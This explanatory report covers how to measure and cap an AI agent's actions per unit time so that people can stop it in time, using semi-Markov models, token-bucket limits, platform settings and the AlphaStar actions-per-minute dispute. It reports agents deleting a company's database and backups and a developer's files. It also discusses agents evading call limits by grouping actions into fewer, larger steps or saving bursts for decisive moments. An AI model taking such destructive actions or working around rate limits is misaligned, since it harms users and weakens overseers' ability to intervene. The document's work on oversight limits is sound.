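# Measuring and limiting how much an AI agent does per unit time

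## Agents, actions and time: the terms and one worked example

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools in a loop to pursue a goal. The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Without tools, it can only write replies. With access to a file system, an email account or a company's database, it can also change things, and it can keep doing so for hours with nobody watching. Each request the agent makes to a tool, such as reading a file, running a program or sending an email, is a tool call. Programmers took up agents first. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sampled about a million tool calls and found that nearly half were for software engineering.

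People who run agents may want to limit how much an agent does in a given time, but there is no obvious unit for measuring this. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports tool calls lasting from milliseconds to hours in a large record of programmers' everyday use of agents. Calls also vary widely in their effects. Reading a file changes nothing, while nobody can take back an email once a customer has read it.

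### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model combines the user's request, general instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt. It translates the prompt into tokens, which are whole numbers standing for pieces of text. The model then produces new tokens, a few at a time, and the program turns them back into words. Those words are either a reply to the user or a request for a tool call. For a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The loop repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool call.

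In the basic loop, the model chooses what to do only between tool calls. If it starts software tests that take two minutes, it produces nothing until the results come back. Each moment when the agent chooses what to do next is a decision point, and decision points can be seconds or many minutes apart.

Anthropic's developer guide *How the agent loop works* gives a small example. A user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again, sees them pass and reports that it has fixed the bug. In total, the agent makes five tool calls and sends one final message.

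The repair took four turns by the guide's definition, which counts each round trip between the model and its tools as one turn and the closing message as another. GitHub's *The agent loop* counts turns in much the same way for GitHub's coding agent. Anthropic's *Glossary*, however, defines a turn as everything from the user's message to the end of the agent's response, however many tool calls that includes, and Bolin uses the word the same way. By that definition the whole repair was one turn. The difference can confuse anyone setting a limit. Anthropic's developer software has a setting for the maximum number of turns, and a maximum of two would have stopped this agent before it edited anything. Someone who had read only the glossary might expect the same setting to allow two complete jobs. From here on, "turn" has the glossary's meaning.

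A session is a conversation that may contain many turns and that the user can leave and resume later. It is a poor measure of time because it includes the hours when the agent was idle. A subagent is a second copy of the model that does part of the job for the first. It has its own working memory and returns only the result, according to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) treats everything a subagent does as part of the single tool call that launched it, so a record kept this way can show one call when the subagent made fifty.

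### Why anyone would limit the rate

The main reason to limit how much an agent does per unit time is that people must be able to notice a problem, judge it and stop the agent before it does much damage. The time they need for this is the response delay, and an agent can do a lot of harm within it. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database and all the backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public list of AI incidents, reports that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours. The nine-second figure comes from the founder, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. Even if the deletion took several times longer, a person would hardly have had time to read what was happening, let alone object.

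A slower case shows the effect of response delay. In TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted a developer's files. If it deleted them at a steady pace, a person who took one minute to stop it would have lost about 28,000 files and saved about 20,000.

One remedy is to make the agent wait for a person's approval before every action, so that it can go no faster than the person reads. Many users now work without this limit. Anthropic says that on most of its subscription plans, Claude Code starts in a mode where a second AI model reviews most actions in the user's place. In its study of autonomy, the company argues that effective oversight does not require approval of every action, as long as people can step in when it matters. If that is right, oversight depends heavily on whether they can step in quickly enough.

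A speed limit caps how much an agent may do per minute or per hour. A limit on time alone caps the length of an unattended run, which is a stretch in which the agent works with no human input. Once the agent reaches that limit, a person must check on it and let it continue.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for how its models should behave, requires the user and the agent to share an understanding of what the agent may do. This understanding must always include a "shutdown timer". When the timer runs out, the agent stops acting until someone confirms a new arrangement. Any subagents must keep to the same terms. In one of OpenAI's examples, the agent has 24 hours to book a business trip and may spend up to $4,000, but the timer doesn't limit how fast it makes the bookings.

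A rate limit and a required stop together cap how many actions an agent can take before a person looks. An agent limited to five tool calls a minute and stopped every 40 minutes can make at most 200 calls between stops. Without the stops, it could make 2,400 calls in eight hours overnight, and the stops alone wouldn't limit how much damage it could do in the first nine seconds. Developers can also cap total round trips or total spending, which ends a run regardless of how long it has taken. Anthropic's software allows both caps but sets neither by default.

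How fast companies should develop new AI models is a different question from how fast an existing agent should act.

### The one-hour log

In this invented example, a small shop has an agent that maintains its software and answers its customers' mail. In one hour the agent makes 300 tool calls, one at a time and without subagents. The last two columns give an assumed undo time for each kind of action, meaning the person-minutes needed to fix its effects if the action was wrong.

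| Action | Number | Time each | Total tool time | Undo cost each (person-minutes) | Total undo cost (person-minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | 240 | 0.5 s | 2 min | 0 | 0 |
| Editing a file | 40 | 1.5 s | 1 min | 0.1 | 4 |
| Running the tests | 12 | 120 s | 24 min | 0 | 0 |
| Emailing a customer | 6 | 2 s | 12 s | 10 | 60 |
| Running a script that overwrites 5,000 customer records | 1 | 3 s | 3 s | 250 | 250 |
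| Deployment (putting the new software into use) | 1 | 165 s | 2 min 45 s | 16 | 16 |
| **Total** | **300** | | **30 min** | | **330** |

The tools run for half the hour. The model writes for the other half, spending six seconds and 500 tokens before each call, or 150,000 tokens in all. The time between one decision point and the next therefore ranges from 6.5 seconds, when the agent reads a file, to 171 seconds, for the deployment. Semi-Markov decision processes, a branch of mathematics, deal with choices spaced this unevenly. The agent works alone for 40 minutes, asks the shopkeeper one question, gets an answer at once and works alone for another 20 minutes. A skilled person would need five hours to do the same work.

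The times for undoing each action are guesses, and methods for making better estimates come later in the report. A wrong edit takes a few seconds to reverse. After a wrong email, someone has to find out what the customer now believes and write again. Undoing the script takes 0.05 person-minutes, or three seconds, per record, assuming the shop still has the old records. PocketOS lost its backups too, so the true figure there would have been far higher. The total of 330 person-minutes is not a forecast, because it assumes that every action in the hour was wrong and had to be repaired.

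The durations of the log's tool calls are spread much like those Zhu and colleagues found in about 430,000 calls by 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex. In their data, calls longer than a minute made up 4% of the total but took 85% of the tool time. In the log, 13 of the 300 calls (also about 4%) last longer than a minute, and they take 89% of the tool time. The amount of writing is also about right, since the study's totals work out to about 430 tokens per call. The log's model writes rather fast, at 83 tokens a second, compared with a median of about 47 for the Claude models in the study and 34 for Codex, though Anthropic mentions a paid option that makes one of its models write two and a half times faster than usual.

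The even split between model and tools is less typical. *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of the computing resources that agents use, reports that tools took 20% of active time on average with one model and 35% with another, with individual tasks ranging from 0% to 86%. Yuan and colleagues measured at most 29% on a set of general-assistant tasks. An hour with twelve long test runs therefore has a high share of tool time, but one within the range reported for individual tasks.

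The shop's agent also takes a larger share of hard-to-reverse actions than most agents do. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible, and the company's example of such a call is an email to a customer. The six emails alone make up 2% of the shop's log. All of these comparisons rely on data from programmers' work, because that is the data available, and none of the studies recorded an hour in a shop.

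### How much did the agent do?

The log supports several answers to this question, all of them correct.

| What to count | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 300 calls ÷ 60 minutes | 5 calls a minute |
| Writing by the model | 150,000 tokens ÷ 1,800 seconds of writing | 83 tokens a second |
| Work, in human terms | the time a skilled person would need | 5 human hours |
| Possible repair | the sum of all undo costs | 330 person-minutes |

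These figures do not rise and fall together, so it matters which of them a limit uses. If the agent never ran the script, the hour would be nine seconds shorter and the agent would still make five calls a minute, to within a tenth of a percent. But the possible repair would drop from 330 person-minutes to 80, because that single call, whose tool ran for three seconds, accounted for three-quarters of the original total.

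Or suppose the shop switches to a model that writes twice as fast, at 167 tokens a second, and otherwise behaves identically. The tools take as long as before, so the job takes 45 minutes instead of 60, and calls per minute rise by only a third, to 6.7. *Making agents fast*, by the engineer Alderson (2026), gives a similar example with rough numbers, in which tools and other delays take up more of the time and doubling the model's speed makes the agent only 1.25 times faster. The shop's job is still five human hours of work and could still need 330 person-minutes of repair, but the agent now does it in less time.

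The table leaves out the 40 minutes that the agent spent alone because they do not measure how much it did. A limit based only on time would use that figure and no other.

That leaves four views of what a limit should measure: the agent's actions per minute, the time it runs without a person, the amount of work it does (measured in human hours or in computation), and the consequences of what it does.

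## Defining a rate when actions last different lengths of time

Limiting a rate requires dividing an amount by a time, which is easy to get wrong when one action takes 6.5 seconds and another takes 171. The mathematics for this case was developed from a simpler model in which every action takes equally long.

### One tick per action

The simpler model is the Markov decision process. At each step an agent is in some state, meaning everything about its situation that affects what can happen next. It picks an action, and one step later it receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. The process is called "Markov" because the probability of each new state depends only on the current state and the action. The reward can represent anything that builds up as the agent works, such as useful work, money or person-minutes of possible repair.

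The agent usually tries to maximise a discounted total,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

This model measures time only in steps. Sutton, Precup and Singh point out in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999) that it has no way to represent a course of action that lasts a variable amount of time. Suppose the shop buys a faster computer, and each test run in the one-hour log takes 12 seconds instead of 120. The agent now finishes in 38.4 minutes. The possible repair per step is still 330 ÷ 300 = 1.1 person-minutes, so a limit per step would treat the two cases alike, even though the possible repair per minute has risen from 5.5 person-minutes to 8.6.

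Discounting by steps is also a problem because the agent would look much further ahead in time when its actions were slow. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, rewards more than about 100 steps away count for little. For the shop's agent, 100 average steps last 20 minutes, but 100 test runs would last three and a half hours.

### Letting the time vary

A semi-Markov decision process has no fixed time step. *Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a Markov decision process in which the time between two decision points is random. When the agent picks action a in state s, the model gives the joint probability of the next state and the holding time τ (tau), which is the time until the agent chooses again. The probability is joint because the next state and the holding time are often linked. For example, a test run that crashes at once has a short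 holding time and leaves the agent with a crash to deal with.

The process is only "semi" Markov because, partway through an action, predicting what comes next requires knowing both the state and how long the action has been running. For example, a two-minute test run is about to end if it started 119 seconds ago, but not if it started one second ago. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (2026) notes that the model reduces to the ordinary Markov model if every holding time is exactly one unit.

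Discounting now depends on elapsed time, so a reward that arrives after time τ is worth γ^τ times its full value. If γ is 0.99 per minute, waiting for a file read reduces the value of whatever follows by 0.1%, and waiting for the deployment reduces it by 2.8%.

### The rate is a ratio of averages

For rates there is a simpler approach that doesn't discount at all. It uses the long-run average per unit of time, which a classic result called the renewal-reward theorem gives as

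long-run rate = expected amount per decision ÷ expected holding time.

After a large number n of decisions, the total amount is close to n times the average amount per decision, and the elapsed time is close to n times the average holding time. Dividing the total amount by the elapsed time cancels n, leaving the average amount divided by the average holding time. Some action is probably still unfinished at any given moment, but *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options* (Fruit and Lazaric, 2017) shows that this doesn't affect the long-run rate, because one holding time becomes a negligible share of the elapsed time.

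The basic form of the theorem assumes that each repetition is independent of the last. Tool calls don't meet this assumption, since an agent that has just edited a file is likely to test it. The usual solution is to apply the theorem to longer cycles that are independent of each other, such as complete jobs.

For the one-hour log, the average possible repair is 1.1 person-minutes per decision and the average holding time is 60 ÷ 300 = 0.2 minutes. The rate is 1.1 ÷ 0.2 = 5.5 person-minutes of possible repair per minute.

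Working out a rate for each of the 300 actions and then averaging those rates gives about 7.2, which is wrong.

| Action | Holding time | Its own rate (person-minutes per minute) | Share of decisions | Share of the hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | 6.5 s | 0 | 80% | 43.3% |
| Editing a file | 7.5 s | 0.8 | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| Running the tests | 126 s | 0 | 4% | 42% |
| Emailing a customer | 8 s | 75 | 2% | 1.3% |
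| Overwriting the records | 9 s | 1,667 | 0.33% | 0.25% |
| Deployment | 171 s | 5.6 | 0.33% | 4.75% |

Each action's rate should be weighted by the action's share of the hour, but a simple average weights it by the action's share of the decisions. Test runs add no possible repair and fill 42% of the hour, yet the simple average gives them a weight of only 4%. It also gives the brief script with a lot of possible repair a third more weight than it should. The mistake is easy to catch here because the simple average of 7.2 person-minutes per minute would produce 431 person-minutes of possible repair in an hour, and the log contains 330.

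In *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026) illustrate the same error with speeds. Someone who drives a certain distance at 20 km/h and the same distance again at 40 km/h averages about 26.7 km/h, not 30, because the slow half takes twice as long. The harmonic mean, which is the number of speeds divided by the sum of their reciprocals, gives the correct answer. They propose estimating all such rates with a version of the harmonic mean adapted to allow zeros and negative numbers.

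For the log, the adapted mean gives about 0.15 person-minutes per minute, which is about 36 times too low. The harmonic mean works for the driver because both stretches cover the same distance, but the shop's actions carry anywhere from 0 to 250 person-minutes. The proposal does address a real difficulty, since a running total since the beginning responds slowly when conditions change and one freak event can dominate it. But a running total over the past hour would also respond to change, and anyone trying to limit damage wants the freak event to count.

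Rare events do make the long-run rate hard to estimate. The figure of 5.5 is exact for the hour in the log but a poor forecast of the next hour, because the script that accounts for most of the total ran only once. If such scripts come at random, one in an hour is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from one in 40 hours to five or six an hour (a 95% interval). The long-run rate could then be as low as 1.4 or as high as 24.

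### The price of a minute

An agent can also use a rate to choose what to do. Its best choices satisfy the average-reward equation, which Fruit and Lazaric give for semi-Markov processes:

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) − g·τ(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) ]

The term r(s,a) is the expected reward from taking action a in state s, and τ(s,a) is the expected holding time. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, each with its probability p(s′|s,a). The value v(s) measures the advantage of starting in state s, and g is the best long-run rate the agent can achieve.

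The term g·τ is the reward the agent would normally have earned in the time the action takes, so g is the reward given up per unit of time. An action is worthwhile only if its reward, plus any improvement in the agent's position, is greater than g·τ.

The reward here is useful work. The shop's agent does five human-hours of work in one hour, or five human-minutes per minute. If that is the highest rate it can achieve, a 2.1-minute test run takes time in which it could have done 10.5 human-minutes of other work. The test is worthwhile only if it advances the work by more than that, perhaps by catching a bug that would take longer to find later.

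If the model then writes twice as fast, the job takes 45 minutes and g rises to 6.7. The agent now forgoes 13.7 human-minutes of other work during the same test run, even though the run is slightly shorter than before. An agent that maximises work per minute therefore has more reason to skip slow checks as the rest of its work speeds up.

The agent needs to know g to choose well, but g depends on how well it chooses. It can start with a guess and refine it. Suppose it has two methods, one that earns 3 units in one minute and one that earns 10 units in five minutes. It compares them by subtracting g from the earnings for each minute a method takes. With g at 0, the long method wins, 10 to 3. That method earns 2 units a minute, so the agent sets g to 2. The short method now scores 3 − 2 = 1 and the long one 10 − 10 = 0, so the short one wins. It earns 3 units a minute, so the agent sets g to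 3. The short method still wins, with 3 − 3 = 0 against 10 − 15 = −5, so the agent can stop.

In *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Tian and Yang (2026) train a language model with an approximate form of this procedure. The model repeatedly proposes a program for a machine-learning task. Each program's score is its performance on the task minus a penalty for its running time. The method estimates the penalty per unit of time from earlier programs. With the same time budget, a small model trained this way outscored one trained without the penalty by 19.2% on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks, and by 85.7% on a task called NanoGPT.

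The repair that an agent's actions might require is a poor choice as the only quantity in this equation, because an agent whose only goal was to minimise it could stop working. A limit caps a rate while the agent pursues another goal, which makes it a constraint on a semi-Markov process.

### Options

So far an action has been whatever the agent does between two decision points. But people often make one decision that covers a long series of smaller ones. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a traveller who decides to visit a distant city, then decides whether to fly or drive, and so on down to the muscle movements needed to phone for a taxi.

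They call any such course of action an option, and define it by three things:

- a start set, the states in which the agent may begin it;
- a policy, the rule for choosing actions while it lasts;
- a stopping rule, which gives the probability of ending in each state the agent reaches.

"Fix the failing tests" could be an option for the shop's agent. The option can begin whenever a test has failed, its policy is to read, edit and test again, and it stops when all the tests pass. The stopping rule may also depend on elapsed time, so an unattended run that must end after 40 minutes is also an option. A single action is an option that always stops after one step.

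Sutton and colleagues prove that if an agent in a Markov decision process chooses only among a fixed set of options, and completes each one it chooses, its choices form a semi-Markov decision process. The proof consists mostly of checking definitions. A semi-Markov decision process needs a set of states, a set of choices, an expected reward for each choice, and joint probabilities for the next state and the time taken. The original process and each option's policy and stopping rule determine all of these. The one condition is that what happens during an option can depend only on events since it began.

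Carrying every option through to the end can be wasteful. The agent could instead check at each step whether to drop the current option and choose again. Sutton and colleagues prove that an agent that interrupts only when choosing again has a higher expected value never does worse overall than one that always finishes its options, and does strictly better if there is any chance that it will interrupt.

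In one of their examples, an agent crosses a space by heading for one landmark after another. The trip takes 600 steps if the agent must reach each landmark before turning towards the next, and 474 if it can interrupt a leg early and cut the corner. The best route, chosen one step at a time, takes 425. Wan, Naik and Sutton, in *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021), extend interruption to agents that maximise a long-run rate of reward.

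This result supports building stopping points into long actions, since an agent that uses them well loses nothing by having them. It doesn't show that every interruption helps, because the proof assumes that the agent values its choices correctly and that reconsidering takes no time or other resources. The proof also doesn't cover a person who stops the agent without knowing what state things are in. If someone halts the shop's script halfway, 2,500 customer records are new and 2,500 are old, which could be worse than either finishing or never starting.

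### How grouping changes the count

Options also show that the number of decisions is an unreliable measure, because the same behaviour can contain many decisions or few, depending on how much each one covers.

In the log, the agent reads 240 files with 240 tool calls. If it instead wrote one script to read them all, the number of calls would fall from 300 to 61, but the agent would still have read the same files, sent the same emails and overwritten the same records. If it updated the 5,000 customer records one call at a time, the hour's work would take 5,299 calls. The shopkeeper made two decisions in that hour, one to start the agent and one to answer its question.

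Some totals don't depend on how events are grouped. The hour can be written as a sequence of n small events, where event i has an amount cᵢ and a duration τᵢ. Grouping the events cuts the sequence into k consecutive blocks, and each block's amount and duration are the sums of the cᵢ and τᵢ inside it. Because each event belongs to exactly one block, every grouping gives the same total amount and the same total time, and therefore the same ratio of amount to time. The number of blocks, however, can be anything from 1 to n.

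A count of blocks fails because it gives every block the value 1, whatever the block contains. Counting a fixed kind of event, such as emails sent, works because six emails count as six whether the agent sends them in six calls or one. Regrouping the actions also leaves a discounted total unchanged if the discount depends on elapsed time, but not if it depends on the number of decisions.

The time needed to undo actions passes the test only if the times for separate actions can be added together. The log's total is based on an assumed three seconds of repair for each of the 5,000 records. If the shopkeeper could restore all of them from one backup in ten minutes, the repair would take ten minutes whether the agent had damaged one record or all of them, and adding up a separate time for each record would overstate the total.

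The proof also assumes that the events and their timing stay the same, but an agent that switched to one script would change the timing. It would skip 239 six-second pauses for writing and finish in 36.1 minutes. Its calls per minute would drop from 5 to 1.7, but its possible repair per minute would rise from 5.5 person-minutes to 9.1, because the same risky actions would fall within a shorter time. This agent would stay under a limit on calls per minute more easily than the original one, while the people watching it would have less time to react.

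### Charging for decisions

Grouping work into options can also benefit the agent itself. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) argue that options are useful because choosing takes time and computing power. If it took neither, an agent could in theory choose again at every step and would not need options. They add a deliberation cost, written η (eta), which applies whenever the agent switches to a new option but not when it continues with the current one.

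The cost per step falls as an option gets longer. Ignoring discounting, an option that continues after each step with probability 0.9 lasts ten steps on average, so its cost per step is a tenth of η. An option that always stops after one step incurs the full η at every step. The agent also switches options only when it expects to gain more than η by doing so, which gives the current option a margin of safety. Harb and colleagues found that adding the cost improved performance on Atari video games.

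The shop's agent already has something like this in the time it spends writing before each call. If it made 61 decisions instead of 300, its total writing time would fall from 30 minutes to about six.

A limit on tool calls adds a second deliberation cost, imposed from outside the agent. If calls are scarce, an agent still trying to finish its work will probably put more into each one. It would then take fewer, larger actions, leaving fewer decision points at which a person or a program could check what comes next.

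No experiment here measures how far tool-using agents would go in this direction, but a related result suggests the effect could be large. In *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Shen and Henderson (2026) studied language models that divide much of their network into parts called experts and use only a few for each token. They trained a controller to decide when to switch to a different set of experts, with a penalty for each switch. In one model, the share of tokens at which a switch happened fell from over 50% to below 5%, and the model kept up to 90% of its original accuracy. These switches happen inside the model and have no effects of their own, so the result shows only that a penalty per decision can change how decisions are grouped.

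### Ever shorter steps

Actions can also be divided into smaller and smaller pieces. A robot or a game-playing program may act at fixed intervals that its designer chooses. At 10 actions a second it takes 36,000 actions an hour, and at 50 a second it takes 180,000, though it may be making much the same movements. As the interval shrinks towards zero, the hourly count grows without bound.

Each action also matters less when steps are shorter. Baird (1993), in *Advantage Updating*, explains why this is a problem for Q-learning, a common method in which an agent learns the value of taking each action once and acting as well as possible from then on. Holding a steering wheel the wrong way for a second may matter, but doing it for a millisecond hardly does, because the driver corrects it at once. With very short steps, all the actions available in a state have almost the same value. The agent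 can no longer tell which is best, because small errors in its value estimates are larger than the differences between the actions' true values.

In *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) prove that in smoothly changing systems, where each step lasts δt, the choice of a single action changes the total value by an amount roughly proportional to δt. In their experiments, standard methods broke down when the steps became short.

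Baird's remedy is to divide the difference by the length of the step, which gives an advantage per unit of time that settles to a useful value as the steps shrink. In simulations with noise or short steps, learning from this advantage was over 100,000 times faster. Tallec and colleagues rescale the rest of the model in the same way, making each reward proportional to the step length δt and discounting by elapsed time. So for a machine that acts almost continuously, amounts per second remain meaningful at any step length, unlike amounts per action.

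The result depends on an action's effects shrinking with the time spent on it, but the effects of tool calls, such as deleting a database, often don't. If the PocketOS deletion had been split into shorter steps, many of them would have been harmless, but at least one would still have permanently destroyed data. An agent that moves a mouse pointer and then clicks "delete" takes both kinds of action within about a second.

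### Agents that use language models

The semi-Markov process suits these agents better than the fixed tick because their actions vary so much in duration. Tian and Yang describe a constant unit of time per action as the traditional assumption in reinforcement learning, and point out that it doesn't hold for agents of this kind. In practice, the assumption usually means counting one tool call as one tick. Tian and Yang's own method drops the fixed tick but counts a whole program as one action, so the rate still depends heavily on the researcher's choice of unit.

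A semi-Markov process is still an imperfect model of an agent. The state would have to include the agent's whole conversation, every file it can reach and whatever its customers currently believe, and the agent sees only part of that. The process also allows only one action at a time, while an agent with several subagents may have many under way. The holding times of these actions overlap, so their sum exceeds the clock time. Dividing the total effects of all the subagents by clock time is a safer way to measure a rate.

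Actions that nobody can undo pose a more serious difficulty, because they can violate the conditions under which a single best long-run rate exists. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves its results for processes in which, roughly, the agent can always get back to any state that it could keep returning to. An agent that has deleted the only copy of a database can't recover it, and its best achievable rate may be permanently lower.

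The long-run rate can also hide a large loss, because averaging any single loss over enough time brings the rate close to zero. If an agent did 10,000 person-minutes of damage in nine seconds and then worked harmlessly for a year, its average would be about 0.02 person-minutes a minute, far below the shop's 5.5. A limit meant to prevent that kind of damage has to apply to a fixed, fairly short period or to individual actions.

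## First view: count actions per minute

The simplest way to limit an agent over a short period is to cap how many actions it takes. The case for this is mostly practical. Nobody has to judge what an action was worth or how much harm it might do, so two people counting the same log will get the same number. A program between the agent and its tools can also check the count before each action and refuse any that would exceed the cap, whereas the harm from a bad email is only known later. Companies have long limited requests to protect their servers from overload, so the software already exists.

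The agent doesn't have to cooperate either, because a program separate from the model does the counting. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a gateway that passes agents' requests on to tools and models. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* argues that limits belong in the gateway because every call goes through it, however the agent behaves. But a gateway can only count the calls that reach it, so a script that changes 5,000 records still counts as one call.

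### Windows and buckets

A fixed window divides time into equal periods, such as minutes, and allows N actions in each. The program counts each action, refuses further actions once the count reaches N, and resets the count to zero when the next period starts. The weakness is that an agent can fit two periods' worth of actions into a short burst around the reset. With a limit of 10 a minute, it could take 10 actions in the last half-second before 12:01 and 10 more in the first half-second after it, for a total of 20 in one second, without breaking the limit.

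A sliding window counts the actions in the past minute instead of resetting a count every minute. The program stores the time of every recent action. Before each new action, it discards the times that are more than a minute old and allows the action only if fewer than N remain. The agent therefore can't take more than N actions in any 60-second period, but it can still take all N in one second and then wait 59 seconds.

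A bucket limit works with credit, which builds up at a steady rate r to a maximum b. When the agent requests an action, the program adds the credit that has built up since the last request, up to the maximum. If the balance is at least 1, it subtracts 1 and lets the action through. Otherwise it refuses the action or makes it wait. In any period of length t, the agent can take at most

b + r·t

actions, because it starts the period with at most b in credit, gains at most r·t during it, and spends one credit per action. The program needs to remember only two numbers, the balance and the time of the last request.

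The three methods allow different bursts even when the long-run limit is 10 actions a minute in each case.

| Limit | Most actions in any second | Most in any minute | Most in any hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 10 a minute | 20 | 20 | 610 |
| Sliding window, 10 a minute | 10 | 10 | 600 |
| Bucket, b = 10, r = 10 a minute | 10 | 20 | 610 |

The bucket formula also gives the maximum number of actions an agent can take before someone stops it. If a person needs two minutes to stop the agent, the agent can take at most b + 2r actions in that time, with r in actions per minute.

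Choosing r and b is harder. The shop's agent averages five calls a minute over the hour, but it makes about nine a minute when reading files and fewer during the long test runs. If the shopkeeper sets r to five a minute and b to 10, reading all 240 files in a row takes 46 minutes instead of 26. To avoid any delay, b would have to be about 110.

### What agent platforms limit

Microsoft's *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting*, a tutorial for the company's agent governance software, uses bucket limits that are higher for agents their operators trust more. By default, a new or untrusted agent can make 5 requests a second, with bursts of up to 10. A standard agent can make 20 a second, with bursts of up to 40, and the most trusted agents can make 100 a second, with bursts of up to 200.

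These limits are far too loose to help a person keep up. In one minute, even an untrusted agent could make 10 + 5 × 60 = 310 requests, more than the shop's agent makes in an hour. The limits are better suited to keeping an agent stuck in a loop from overloading a server. Operators can set lower limits, but the tutorial's example of one request a second with bursts of two would still allow 62 requests in the first minute. The count can also serve as an alarm, since repeatedly exceeding the limit is one of the software's listed reasons for shutting an agent down.

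Giving each agent its own bucket creates a loophole, because ten agents can together take ten times as many actions as one. Microsoft's software therefore has a second type of limit, under which a request needs credit in both the agent's own bucket and a bucket shared by all the agents.

AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* describes limits on requests per second or per minute. Each request counts as one unit, whether it takes 50 milliseconds or 90 seconds. Companies can set separate limits for each user, group of users, tool or model. In one of AWS's examples, a group of users shares 100 requests a minute and no single user may make more than 20.

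AgentCore has two other limits that partly make up for treating all requests alike. One caps the input and output tokens a model processes each minute. The other caps the number of open connections, so a request that takes 100 seconds counts toward the limit for all 100 seconds.

AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* warns customers not to rely on these limits alone for security, because they "fail open". If the service that checks the limits breaks down, the gateway lets requests through. This makes sense for managing traffic, where refusing every customer would be worse than a short overload. A limit meant to keep an agent slow enough for people to stop it should instead block actions when it can't count them.

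GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes a different approach for agents that run automatically on its software-development platform. By default, a workflow (an automated job) can assign work to only one other agent and start only one other workflow. Operators can raise these caps, but the system still waits 10 seconds between assignments and 5 seconds between workflow starts, and nobody can turn these delays off. These limits are meant to prevent exponential growth. If every agent could start three more, the fifth round alone would add 243 agents. A general limit on each agent's calls would hardly slow this growth, because starting three agents takes only three calls.

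### Which actions count: the AlphaStar dispute

In 2019, people argued at length about how to count a machine's actions in StarCraft II, a video game in which players build bases and command armies in real time. Because players don't take turns, anyone who can give more orders per minute has an advantage. Players measure this speed in actions per minute, or APM, but there is no standard way to calculate it, according to *Actions per Minute*, an entry in the StarCraft encyclopedia Liquipedia.

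In December 2018, the AI company DeepMind tested its program AlphaStar against two professional players, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz. AlphaStar won all ten games. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement the next month, reported that the program averaged 277 actions a minute, Komincz 390 and Wünsch 678. DeepMind took this as a sign that AlphaStar had won by making better decisions, not by clicking faster.

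Many viewers objected that the comparison was misleading, since professionals make a lot of clicks that do nothing. Five days later DeepMind clarified that Wünsch's figure was so high partly because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of either player.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined recordings of the games. In the second game against Komincz, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute and Komincz 270. Over their fastest five seconds, AlphaStar reached a rate of 495 and Komincz 615. Komincz reached his peak early in the game by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving either an order, while AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, and most of its actions were precisely timed orders to its army.

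Korzekwa found 14 occasions in the games against Komincz when AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions a minute over five seconds of combat. In 15 recordings of games between human professionals, players usually peaked at 200 to 350 in combat. He couldn't confidently identify anyone exceeding 400 to 450 unless their actions included redundant clicks or routine orders to their base. He thought AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but found this harder to establish than many critics supposed. Even with a complete list of commands, he had to judge which ones belonged to combat.

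Players can also easily inflate the count. Korzekwa played one game normally and another with many pointless clicks, both against the game's built-in opponent. His average rose from 50 actions a minute to 130, and he played about equally well in both.

AlphaStar seemed to save much of its allowance for the moments when speed mattered most. Any limit with a long averaging period allows this, as does a bucket with a large maximum. An agent for office work might never learn to do this deliberately, but it could still take its riskiest actions in quick succession after a long quiet stretch.

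#### Counting only effective actions

One remedy is to leave out actions that do nothing. StarCraft II reports a second figure, effective actions per minute, which excludes actions such as selecting a unit that is already selected. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's paper on a later version of AlphaStar, gives both figures for online games against human players.

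| Race | All actions per minute: AlphaStar | All actions per minute: humans | Effective actions per minute: AlphaStar | Effective actions per minute: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 260 | 183 | 174 |
| Protoss | 205 | 234 | 187 | 165 |
| Zerg | 259 | 317 | 211 | 205 |

On average, the humans took more actions per minute than AlphaStar with every race, but AlphaStar took a larger number of effective actions. The game's filter for ineffective actions removed about a third of the humans' actions and between 9% and 19% of AlphaStar's.

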